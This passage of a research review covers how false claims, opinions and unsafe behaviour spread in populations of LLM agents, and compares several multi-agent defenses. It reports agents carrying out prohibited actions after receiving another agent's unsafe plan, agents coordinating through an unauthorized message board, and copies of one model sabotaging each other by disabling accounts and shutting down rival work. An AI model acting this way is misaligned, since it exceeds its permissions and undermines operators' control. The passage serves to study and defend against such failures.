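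The researchers next put the measured probabilities into a simulation with no language model and compared it with full runs of 1,000 LLM agents on three networks. The simulation closely reproduced how far each post spread and how many initial sharers it needed to take off, though two posts spread slightly earlier in the full runs. These results were predictions, since the full runs weren't used to set the probabilities. The case was also favorable because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their decisions.

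A simpler version of the simulation, which used an average response regardless of how many contacts an agent had, got the ranking of networks wrong as well as the effect sizes. In the real runs, a post supporting gun ownership spread most easily on a sparse network, where about 3 percent of agents had to start sharing it for it to reach half the population. A network with a few highly connected agents needed more than 5 percent. In the simplified simulation, the post took off from almost nothing on the network with highly connected agents and failed to take off on the sparse one. A designer relying on that simulation to choose the safer network for this post would have wrongly picked the sparse one.

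The chance that an exposed agent adopts a false claim can also stay constant as a network gains links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, placed six copies of Grok 4.3 on three networks and told each one how reliable its own information and its neighbors' reports were. On every network, one-third of the exposed neighbors adopted the false claim. The first agent misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others as the number of links increased, only because it reached more of them.

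The rate was constant because of the experiment's design. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, and those figures favored the false report for two of the six agents. Niu and colleagues therefore call the experiment a test of instruction-following. The result also shows how a reproduction number can mislead when agents differ. On the fully connected network the number was 1.67, well above the threshold of 1, but the claim reached only a third of the other agents because the rest had better information of their own.

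The same paper proves that removing links lowers the reproduction number if every link carries a fixed amount of communication, but does not change it if each sender divides a fixed total among its recipients. A simulation with the wrong assumption could therefore rank link removal far too high or too low.

### A defense that checks each claim

Xie and colleagues also built a defense that checks messages between agents without changing their network. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defense returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message. The defense has three modes for claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them with a warning label, the balanced mode checks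 those from influential agents against outside sources, and the strict mode checks them all.

The team compared these modes with three other defenses. In self-review, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail screens whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard restricts which agent may act next. The test covered three frameworks, three sets of tasks and three kinds of attack, with 40 runs of each combination, or 1,080 runs per defense.

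| Defense | Results free of the false claim | Results both usable and free of it | Tokens per safe result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |

In the paper's separate tests without any defense, about 32 percent of the results from the same frameworks, tasks and attacks were free of the claim. Self-review therefore raised that share by almost nothing, while the strict mode raised it by about 62 percentage points. These figures are averages, and on one framework the fast mode protected only 58 percent of results against one kind of attack.

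The last three defenses rank in the reverse order when the measure is whether the agents produce a usable result. AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the claim from spreading by halting the agents' work. A simulation that tracks only how many agents have adopted a claim would leave out this lost work and rank both defenses above self-review.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe a similar side effect in a population of 128 agents that exchange images. An earlier defense spread a "cure" image from agent to agent to displace a harmful one. In the paper's equations, this can eliminate the infection, but only by making agents retrieve the same image repeatedly, so their conversations lose variety. The paper's own defense removes the harmful image from each affected agent. At most 5.47 percent of agents were ever infected under this defense,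 whereas the share often approached 100 percent under the earlier one.

Parts of the claim-checking defense also depend on each other. In a further test of the strict mode, removing the step that blocks or returns false claims left only 3 percent of results free of the false claim, compared with 2 percent without any defense. The system still detected false claims and used more tokens than any other reduced version, but detection alone gave almost no protection. A simulation that gave detection and blocking separate, additive effects would misrepresent this dependence.

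The fitted equation describes the defense's effect but does not predict it, because Xie and colleagues estimated β for each defense mode from runs that already included the defense. On the star, β fell from 0.42 without a defense to 0.07 in the fast mode and 0.04 in the strict mode, while final coverage fell from 80 percent to 18 and 4 percent. On the mesh, the fast and strict modes had the same fitted values (β = 0.05 and δ = 0), although final coverage was 17 percent in one and 8 percent in the other. Predicting the effect would require measuring how often each mode stops a single false claim and lowering β by that amount before running the full team.

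### Adopting another agent's unsafe plan

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent measured some of the factors behind an outbreak separately. Reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board prompted the work. The paper distinguishes how often an agent starts an unsafe plan from how often it continues one it receives. An agent that rarely starts unsafe plans may still often continue them.

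One study tested LLM agents in 20 simulated workplaces, such as a software release or a medical office. Each agent received a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or unfinished work in which another agent had already planned the prohibited action. A protected log recorded whether the agent took the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Another agent's unsafe plan |
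|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Harmful actions rose from 0–5 percent on normal tasks to 40–95 percent after exposure to an unsafe plan. A simulation that set its spread rate from behavior on normal tasks would therefore greatly underestimate how often exposure leads to harmful actions.

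The direct requests ranked the four models in the same order as the unsafe plans did, but understated DeepSeek's susceptibility by 45 percentage points. This is limited evidence that a simpler test can get the order right while getting the sizes wrong, because two rankings of four models would match by chance 1 time in 24, and each percentage comes from a single run of 20 scenarios. Even the zeros are imprecise, since a model that took no harmful actions in 20 tasks could have a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

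Wu and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak, which would require a reproduction number (R) above 1. In their simplest model, R is the chance of adoption multiplied by the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before it recovers or is isolated. If the chance of adoption is 95 percent, R exceeds 1 with slightly more than one recipient, while at 40 percent it takes more than 2.5. They did not measure the number of recipients or whether an agent that had carried out an unsafe plan would pass it on, and the unsafe plans they used were synthetic.

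It also did not measure recovery. An agent that takes no harmful action may have refused, failed or run out of time. In one set of 60 additional runs, DeepSeek did no harm but also never completed the task safely. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended without a resolution. Counting all 60 runs as recoveries would make the simulated outbreak fade too quickly.

The actual network may also differ from the designer's diagram. The team found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange information under one tool's default settings, and that disabling the receiver's network access prevented this. A simulation based on the intended links would omit such a channel and therefore undervalue any defense that closes it.

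### Real runs do not have one ranking

The ranking of defenses in real runs depends on the task. In the tests of claim checking on data analysis, the strict mode protected 99 percent of results and the fast mode protected 83 percent. On general-knowledge questions, the fast mode protected 93 percent and the strict mode 89 percent, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *INFA-GUARD*, again using only LLM agents. They tested seven defenses in five settings: misleading prompts on three sets of questions, attacks through tools, and false information in agents' memories. They ran every test with both GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, which gives ten rankings. They measured the share of agents behaving wrongly or harmfully after three rounds of discussion. The table shows how many percentage points each defense took off this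 share in two of the settings with Qwen3. A minus sign means the defense increased the share.

| Defense | How it works | General-knowledge questions | Tool attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| INFA-Guard | Replaces attackers and corrects the agents they misled | 38.3 | 10.6 |
| G-Safeguard | Detects suspicious agents and cuts their links | 35.6 | 7.0 |
| Inspector | Reviews and corrects messages | 7.6 | 9.6 |
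| AgentXposed-Guide | Questions agents and redirects suspects | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| AgentXposed-Kick | Questions agents and removes suspects | −1.7 | 6.6 |
| Challenger | Lets agents question each other's answers | −2.7 | 7.3 |
| AgentSafe | Restricts information and checks identities | −5.9 | 14.0 |

AgentSafe was the best defense against tool attacks and the worst on general-knowledge questions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.05, so they are almost unrelated. Choosing INFA-Guard because of the general-knowledge results would lose 3.4 points on tool attacks, while choosing AgentSafe because of the tool-attack results would lose 44.2 points on general knowledge.

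Over all pairs of settings with the same model, tau averages 0.39 and ranges from 0 to 0.81. Changing the model instead of the setting has a similar effect, with an average tau of 0.50. Much of this agreement comes from INFA-Guard, which ranked first or tied for first in nine of the ten rankings. Among the other six defenses, tau between settings averages only 0.20. The best choice is therefore much more stable than the rest of the order in these rankings, but INFA-Guard's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

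Of the 70 results, 13 are worse than with no defense and one is the same. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but six exceed 5 percentage points. The largest was with AgentXposed-Kick on mathematics questions using GPT-4o mini, where the share of agents that went wrong doubled from 18 to 36 percent.

A defense can also help at first and do harm later. On general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o mini, Challenger reduced the share of agents that went wrong from 29 to 17 percent in the first round. By the third round, the share was 44 percent with Challenger and 41 percent without it. Repeated questioning may have led some agents to abandon correct answers, though Zhou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

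Lowering β or raising δ can only reduce coverage, so an equation in which every defense works only in these ways could not produce either result. To represent a defense that backfires, a stylized simulation would need a rule for the damage the defense can do, such as removing a reliable agent or persuading a correct one to change its answer.

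## Opinions in groups of LLM agents: predicting individuals and predicting the group

A false claim spreads as agents adopt it, but agents who disagree about a question can push each other toward either answer. Two studies from 2026 fitted simple rules to thousands of such discussions among LLM agents. They found that a rule can predict each agent's next opinion well and still predict the group's final opinions poorly.

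### A rule borrowed from magnetism

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,600 communities of 32 LLM agents. Each community discussed one question for eight rounds, drawn from 40 competition mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements to accept or reject. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini or on one of three small open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Agents discussing a political statement each received the profile of a different person, and those discussing a mathematics problem each received the worked solution to a different problem.

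A fixed network determined which agents exchanged messages. Links could be friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt accordingly described the sender as someone the agent tends to agree or disagree with. In each round, every agent read its neighbors' latest messages, answered without reasoning, and wrote two sentences defending its answer.

In the Ising model of magnetism, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat makes it flip at random. El and colleagues treat the two answers as up and down. The chance that an agent will agree with a statement in the next round is

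*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* = *g* + *aF* + *bU*

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its profile and the question. *F* is the number of friendly neighbors who currently agree minus the number who disagree, and *U* is the same difference for unfriendly neighbors. The weights *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two kinds of neighbors influence an agent. (The paper uses three weights, which is mathematically equivalent.)

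For GPT-4o mini on political statements, *a* was 3.00 and *b* was −0.47. With these values, an agent that has no leaning of its own and only one neighbor, which agrees with the statement, has a 95 percent chance of agreeing if the neighbor is friendly and a 38 percent chance if it is unfriendly. But *b* was positive in six of the eight combinations of LLM and question type, so even unfriendly neighbors usually pulled agents slightly toward their own view. This helps explain why consensus became more common as the discussions went on.

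### One round ahead and eight rounds ahead

El and colleagues fitted the rule to half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that copies the current opinion would look accurate. To prevent this, they gave equal weight to four cases: agents who switched to each of the two answers, and agents who stayed with each. Copying then scores exactly 50 percent when predicting one round ahead.

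The table shows scores for new questions on new random networks, averaged over the four LLMs and both types of question. In the last column, each rule started from only the initial opinions and generated the later rounds itself.

| Rule | One round ahead | Over eight rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the last known opinion | 50% | 60% |
| Own leaning only | 51% | 51% |
| Leaning and the group's average opinion | 65% | 61% |
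| Leaning and neighbors, with one weight | 60% | 56% |
| Leaning and neighbors, with separate weights | 81% | 68% |

The version with one weight does badly because it assumes that unfriendly neighbors repel an agent as strongly as friendly ones attract it. The full rule has the highest score in both columns, but its lead over the next-best rule falls by more than half when it runs on its own. By plain accuracy, which rewards copying, at least one simpler rule beat it over eight rounds in six of the eight combinations of LLM and question type.

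The rule also worked on kinds of networks absent from its training data. For GPT-4o mini, it scored between 85 and 98 percent one round ahead, and between 60 and 89 percent over eight rounds. A larger test mixed 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On mathematics problems, the full rule scored higher than the group-average rule one round ahead (80 versus 75 percent) but lower over eight rounds (67 versus 71 percent).

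Errors about individuals can also cancel out. The team sorted the communities into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The simulated share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics, even though the simulated agents changed their minds back and forth too often. This accuracy applies only to the overall mix, not to predicting which communities will reverse. Which ones do may be partly unpredictable, since repeated runs of the same community often ended in different types.

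### Better individual predictions, smaller gains for the group

In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalyzed 9,455 of these runs, leaving out 145 with invalid or inconsistent opinions. All the main rules used an agent's current opinion, its initial opinion and the round number. One also used the group's average opinion, and another added the opinions of the agent's neighbors. Itkin then measured how much the neighbors' opinions helped.

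Individual error penalizes wrong predictions more heavily when the rule is more confident. Group error is the gap between the simulated and real average opinions over the eight rounds, on a scale from −1 (everyone disagrees) to 1 (everyone agrees). The percentages below come from the published averages.

| Test | Reduction in individual error | Reduction in group error |
|---|---:|---:|
| New questions | 42% | 10% |
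| New questions on an unfamiliar kind of network | 48% | 7% |

Knowing the neighbors' opinions improved individual predictions in all 16 settings (four LLMs, two types of question and two tests). Group predictions improved much less, and on unfamiliar networks the improvement could be due to chance. The improvement on unfamiliar networks became clear when Itkin gave both prediction rules information about the agents' profiles and the question. On familiar networks, however, it was clear in only two of five further random splits of the questions into training and test sets.

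Large errors also remained. For Qwen on mathematics problems, the group error was about 0.49 even with the neighbors' opinions, so the simulated share of agents choosing an answer was off by about 25 percentage points.

In one setting, Llama agents discussing political statements on unfamiliar networks, more information improved the individual predictions and made the group forecast worse:

| Information about other agents | Individual error | Group error |
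|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Group average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Group average and neighbors | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The two rankings of these rules are exactly reversed (Kendall's tau is −1). This is an extreme case. Itkin chose the setting for closer study because the reversal was so clear, and it covers only six statements. But someone who chose the surrogate that best predicted individuals would have picked the worst of the three for predicting the group.

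### How small errors become large ones

In a test of one-step predictions, the rule receives the agents' real opinions before every prediction, so a mistake in one round cannot affect the next. A surrogate running on its own uses the opinions it has just generated, so its mistakes can affect later rounds.

Suppose half the agents in a group agree with a statement and 2 percent of each side switch in every round, so the split stays at 50–50. A surrogate has the right switching rate for agents who agree but uses 4 percent for those who disagree. It forecasts that 51 percent will agree after one round, an error of 1 point. After eight rounds, its forecast reaches 56.5 percent. The error could grow faster if agents influenced each other, because each agent that wrongly switched would make its neighbors more likely to switch too.

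Itkin observed this kind of feedback in new experiments with a Gemma model. One surrogate used current opinions and those from the previous two rounds. When it ran from the start, the past opinions it had generated shifted the forecast toward agreement by an average of 0.131. The shift fell to 0.020 when the surrogate received the real opinions from the first three rounds.

Fitting a surrogate to short discussions can hide another source of error. Itkin fitted this surrogate to three-round discussions, in which the opinion from two rounds earlier was always the agent's initial opinion, so one cannot tell from the data which of the two mattered. Weights that fitted equally well begin to make different predictions in the fourth round.

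A surrogate that predicts each agent's probabilities perfectly can still get the spread of group outcomes wrong, because it usually draws each agent's choice independently. If 32 agents each have a 50 percent chance of agreeing and choose independently, between 10 and 22 of them will agree about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same choice, either none or all 32 will agree. An intervention that matters only when nearly everyone agrees would appear useless in the first case and important in the second.

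Itkin's mathematical analysis separates errors in predicting individual agents from the correlation between agents' choices. Better individual predictions cannot remove this correlation, which the study did not measure. It could arise if several agents read the same persuasive message, since the surrogate includes only the sender's opinion, not the argument. Copies of one LLM may also make identical choices for other reasons.

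### A finding that did not replicate

In the same experiments, the value of past opinions seemed to depend on the LLM. On about 20 statements, adding opinions from the previous two rounds made group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for a Qwen model. Itkin then fixed the rules and comparisons in advance and collected 192 new discussions of 24 other statements. Neither effect was clear when the forecasts began from the initial opinions, but once the surrogate had received three real rounds, past opinions reduced the squared error for Qwen by 12 percent.

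Itkin also tried a much simpler forecast, the two-state model, which ignores the network. It uses the first three rounds to estimate the chance that an agent who agrees will still agree in the next round, and the chance that an agent who disagrees will switch. The network model kept the weights learned from older statements and used the three rounds only to adjust the agents' general tendency to agree. The table shows the squared error in forecasting the group's average opinion in rounds four to six.

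| Forecast after three real rounds | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-state model | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted network model | 0.013 | 0.144 |
| No further change | 0.015 | 0.025 |

For Qwen, the network model's error was more than ten times that of the two-state model. It was also far larger than the error from assuming that no agent would change its opinion again, which suggests that most Qwen groups had nearly settled by the third round. For Gemma, the network model had the lowest error, but its advantage over the two-state model was not robust.

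The two-state model doesn't include neighbors, so it would give every change to the network an effect size of zero. However well it forecasts, it can't help anyone choose between such changes. The network model is worse at forecasting Qwen groups, but it can rank these changes.

### What a fitted rule can represent

A network rule that uses only agents' opinions predicts that changing the wording of their messages will have no effect. Itkin tested this by replacing the explanations in the messages with a bare statement that the sender agreed or disagreed. Gemma agents then agreed with the claim under discussion about 11 percentage points more often, while the rate for Qwen agents did not change. All of Gemma's average increase came from messages taken from Qwen discussions, so the size of the effect may depend on which model wrote the messages.

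Changing the network will also have little effect if agents agree because they share a preference rather than because they influence each other. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) fitted a similar magnetic rule to three small open models. Each agent on a grid saw its four neighbors' yes-or-no answers and chose its own, with no question to discuss. In all three models, the built-in preference for one answer was much stronger than the neighbors' influence. At the least random setting, the fitted rule for Llama 3.1 8B implies that an agent would choose its preferred answer about 94 percent of the time even if all four neighbors had chosen the other one.

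Neighbors mattered much more in *Physics of Agents*, which included the same Llama model. One likely reason is that El and colleagues kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most, because discussion has little effect when every agent gives the same answer each time. Their weights may overstate how much changing the network would affect answers to ordinary questions.

### An experiment to test the ranking

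Neither *Physics of Agents* nor Itkin's reanalysis tests whether the fitted rules rank interventions correctly. El and colleagues leave controlled changes to links, messages and initial opinions for future work.

Their published runs would already allow a first test, because each question was run four times on each of ten networks. Replacing one network with another can count as an intervention. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) compares networks this way, using only LLM agents. Opinions converged more easily when agents had many links to the opposing camp. The two LLMs behaved differently on comparable networks, so the test should produce a separate ranking for each LLM.

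A suitable outcome is the share of agents with the correct answer after eight rounds on the 20 mathematics problems not used in the fitting. For each LLM, this gives 80 real runs per network. Agents give their first answers before they read any messages, so the network cannot affect those answers. Researchers would start the fitted rule from the same first answers, simulate all ten networks, and choose one as the baseline for effect sizes. They could then compare the simulated and real effects using Kendall's tau, top-choice regret and the calibration slope.

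They would also need to know how stable the real ranking is. They could split the four runs of each problem into two pairs and compute a real ranking from each. A low tau between the two rankings would mean that chance largely determines the order. This is a serious possibility. On one question, a community kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network and reversed it in all four on a grid, but the team says that such consistent differences between networks are uncommon.

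The ten networks also differ in several ways at once, including the number of links and the share that are friendly. A stronger test would run the LLM agents again on new networks with deliberate changes, such as cutting the links of agents that start with the wrong answer, making unfriendly links friendly, or correcting a few initial answers. The researchers would record the rule's predicted ranking before these runs. They should include at least one change to the wording of messages, which the rule cannot represent.

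## Frontier agent populations: thresholds, reversals and identical choices

The rules fitted to opinions in groups of LLM agents assume that a slightly stronger influence has a slightly larger effect. Populations of highly capable agents may instead stay unchanged until an intervention crosses a threshold, and then all the agents shift together. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested a smooth equation against populations running on Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the other experiments described below use only LLM agents.

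### An economy with sixteen positions

In each of Qian's runs, 20 agents repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 was the target and paid a control bonus *c*. A competing incentive paid nothing at the target, rose by *g* per position to a peak of 12*g* at position 12, and then declined. Agents also earned a small bonus for sharing a position with their neighbors. Each agent's prompt included the payouts and its neighbors' positions. Each run lasted 18 rounds, and only the last 12 counted.

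The equation concerns misalignment, which is the agents' average distance from the target:

misalignment ∝ *Vg*/*c*

*V* is the variance of the agents' positions. If *V* stays the same, doubling the control bonus or halving the incentive should halve the misalignment. The equation applies only if the agents remain spread out.

Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before the runs. The main experiment tested every combination of three values of *c* and three of *g* with eight random seeds each, for a total of 72 runs. The agents bunched together in every run. The variance never exceeded 4.85, below the minimum of 5.31 that the plan required; agents spread evenly over the positions would have a variance of 21.25. The verdict under the pre-registered rules was therefore "cannot answer", meaning the runs neither confirmed nor refuted the equation.

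The table shows the average distance from the target.

| Control bonus | Peak incentive 3 | Peak incentive 8.4 | Peak incentive 24 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the control bonus was larger than the peak incentive, every agent went to the target. Otherwise, most populations settled at or near the peak. This pattern was measured in the pre-registered runs, although nobody had predicted it.

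A threshold like this can hide the value of an intervention that works only in combination with another. With a control bonus of 6 and a peak incentive of 24, either tripling the bonus or cutting the incentive to 8.4 reduces the average distance from 11.9 to 10.6. Doing both reduces it to 0, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict a distance of about 9.

In three combinations, the control bonus was between 67 and 75 percent of the peak incentive. In each of these, one of the eight runs ended at the target and the other seven stayed well away from it. The same seed reached the target all three times, which suggests that the starting arrangement affected the outcome more than chance in the model's answers did. If so, the 72 runs are evidence about only eight starting arrangements.

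The experiment is evidence against smooth equations, but not against simple rules in general, because an agent that always picks the position with the highest payout would end up on the correct side in all nine combinations. *Indirect tipping* (2026) also uses a simple averaged model to describe LLM populations that switch conventions once enough agents promote the new one.

However, the highest-payout rule would not work for every model. When Qian ran the same kind of experiment on a much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters), the agents scattered almost evenly and responded to neither payout. Population size may matter too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies dominated three cooperation games in groups of 64, while groups of four sustained more cooperation in two of them.

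### Two levers and one boundary

Another 32 runs directly compared lowering *g* by 0.5 with raising *c* by 0.5. The prediction in the plan was that lowering *g* would reduce misalignment more at both starting points. The formal result was inconclusive because the criterion used the random variation in combinations that met the variance requirement, and no combination met it. Qian therefore treats the comparison as exploratory.

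At the first starting point, *c* was 6 and *g* was 0.7. Raising *c* by 8 percent, to 6.5, increased the average distance from 10.6 to 12.1, but nearly all of this rise came from the one seed that had previously ended at the target. Lowering *g* to 0.2 brought every agent to the target in all eight runs. At the second starting point, *c* was 18, the agents were already at the target, and neither change had any effect.

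Both changes were 0.5, but they altered the payoffs by different amounts. Lowering *g* by 0.5 cut the peak incentive, which is 12*g*, by 6 points, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the control bonus rose by only half a point. The result does not show that reducing incentives is generally better than increasing control. In the main experiment, raising the control bonus from 6 to 18 also brought every agent to the target.

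The smooth equation ranked the two levers correctly at the first starting point but got the sizes of their effects wrong. With *V* held constant, it implies that raising *c* would reduce misalignment by 8 percent and lowering *g* by 71 percent. The measured reductions were zero and 100 percent.

A smooth simulation in which equal percentage changes have equal effects could still misrank these levers. Suppose a designer starting from the same point can either raise the control bonus by 35 percent or cut the incentive by 33 percent. The simulation would rank the bonus increase higher because it is the larger change. But the increase would bring the bonus only to 8.1, still below the peak incentive of 8.4, while the cut would lower the peak incentive to 5.6, below the bonus of 6. If agents follow the higher payout, only the cut would change their behavior, and it would move all of them. Qian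 did not test values this close to the boundary, where the switch may be less sharp.

### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

An intervention's effect can also reverse without a threshold. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) gave some or all agents in groups of ten a safety instruction of about 200 tokens to respect human dignity, refuse harmful requests and resist group pressure. The agents lived in a fictional closed facility whose managers, over 15 turns, increasingly pressed them to coerce and exclude each other.

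The outcome was an index of group harm calculated from keywords and punctuation. The index rises when agents write more private thoughts or sexual content and falls when they use more protective language. All three measures are on a common statistical scale.

The first study used Llama 3.3 70B, with 15 runs per condition. It was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. Giving the instruction to all ten agents, rather than none, lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The Japanese estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 1.92.

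Fukui then extended the experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 runs with the same model. The index fell in eight languages, including English, German and Russian, and rose in the other eight, including Japanese, Dutch and Arabic. Chance alone would put some languages in each group, so Fukui registered the two groups before collecting runs with three, five or seven instructed agents. The instruction clearly reduced the index in the first group. The index did not change significantly in the second group. This is evidence that the instruction failed to help there, but not that it did harm.

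The additional runs partly support the division. As the number of instructed agents rose from three to seven, the average index moved in the expected direction in 12 of the 16 languages, though several of the changes were tiny. The paper also lists some much larger effects that do not match its averages. For Dutch, it reports an increase of 1.87, but the averages with zero and ten instructed agents differ by only 0.19.

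The conclusion here also depends on the choice of outcome. The two groups clearly differed on only one part of the index, private thoughts. Sexual content fell by almost the same amount in both, and protective language rose in both. Someone who considers private thoughts harmless could conclude that the instruction helped in both groups.

A third, preregistered study added a second intervention, an instruction to address individuals by name when protecting them. Fukui hoped this would make vague appeals to group harmony more specific. The table shows the average index for Llama, where lower is better. Values are comparable only within a column.

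| Instruction to all ten agents | English | Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +1.58 | −0.67 |
| Safety instruction | −0.86 | −0.12 |
| Safety instruction and use of names | +0.49 | +0.43 |

The safety instruction alone ranks above the longer version in both languages, so Kendall's tau for these two interventions is 1. But in Japanese, both did worse than no instruction. Someone who relied on the English ranking would pick the safety instruction and end up 0.55 points worse off in Japanese than with no instruction, although a difference of that size could be due to chance with 15 runs per condition. Leaving the no-instruction condition out of the ranking avoids the inflated agreement that Wade-Malone and colleagues found, but it can conceal that every intervention is harmful.

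Fukui tested two other models with ten runs per condition, and neither showed the increase in Japanese. The next table gives the safety instruction's effect in standard deviations.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

Only the two Llama results and GPT-4o mini's English result are statistically significant. The instruction was always in English, even when the agents conversed in Japanese. Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch, rather than the Japanese language itself, could explain the reversal. No native speakers checked the translated materials.

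To represent these results, a stylized simulation would need a separate effect of the safety instruction for each combination of model and language.

### Agents that make the same choice

Stylized simulations usually draw each agent's choice independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which copies of the same model behaved much more alike than independent choices would allow for. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their own version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at once.

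Identical choices can overload a shared resource, though they are harmless when the choice is a name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. A simulation in which a few agents behave this way and the rest wait their turn would underestimate the benefit of limiting requests.

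Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much correlation matters. If each of *N* agents has the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of their average action is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Only the second term shrinks as the population grows. The researchers gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each trade not explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. This part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the formula's first term was 0.010. For 100 agents, the formula gives a variance of about 0.010, nearly 50 times the 0.0002 expected if the agents were independent.

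Some of this correlation may reflect sensible reactions to the same information, since the scenarios also varied in price trends and analysts' opinions. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies may therefore do little to make agents independent. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

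Correlation need not change a ranking based on average outcomes, because it affects how much the group's behavior varies, not the average choice. It matters more for defenses that rely on one agent catching another's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful messages, and a designer can either add a second reviewer or cut the first one's miss rate to 5 percent. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the two together miss 1 percent, so adding a reviewer is better. If they make identical mistakes, they still miss 10 percent, so improving the first is better. The ranking reverses once the second reviewer misses more than half of the messages that the first missed.

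Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) cites research on more than 350 LLMs in which models, especially the more accurate ones, gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared LLM agents with people and found that the LLMs' choices were substantially more alike than people's when nothing rewarded matching.

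Whether identical reactions help or harm can depend on the information agents share. Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with LLM agents in a simulated market. With neutral commentary, the LLM agents kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. In another condition, every agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were LLM agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone, which reversed the ranking. This was a severe test with only three seeds per condition, and some of the effect may come from agents obeying an explicit instruction.

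Identical agents can also end up with unequal wealth. In a separate part of Qian's study, agents bet on a random outcome and the winners shared the pool. Two agents with the same information should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome, so a single different choice could leave them permanently unequal. A simulation that gave both agents the same behavior would not show this inequality.

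Simple theory also succeeded in the betting experiment, where a formula predicted differences in the growth of agents' wealth from differences in their information, with errors within the pre-registered limit. The formula must hold mathematically when agents state the correct probabilities, so the result mainly shows that Claude Opus 4.8 could work them out.

### Differences between models

A simulation calibrated on one model can also become outdated when developers release the next one. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a shared machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents initially had no information about one another. They began to sabotage each other's work, for example by disabling accounts or writing programs that repeatedly shut down another agent's version.

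How these conflicts ended depended strongly on the model. In 98 percent of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. An intervention such as adding a mediator could therefore raise the truce rate by at most 2 percentage points with Mythos 5, but by much more with the older models. A mediator that ranks first for one generation could be almost useless for the next. But Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out before making peace, so a mediator that prevented these lockouts might still help.

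In another test, each member of a four-agent group had only some of the facts needed to choose between two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Giving every agent all the facts could therefore add about 15 percentage points with Mythos 5 and more than 60 with the others.

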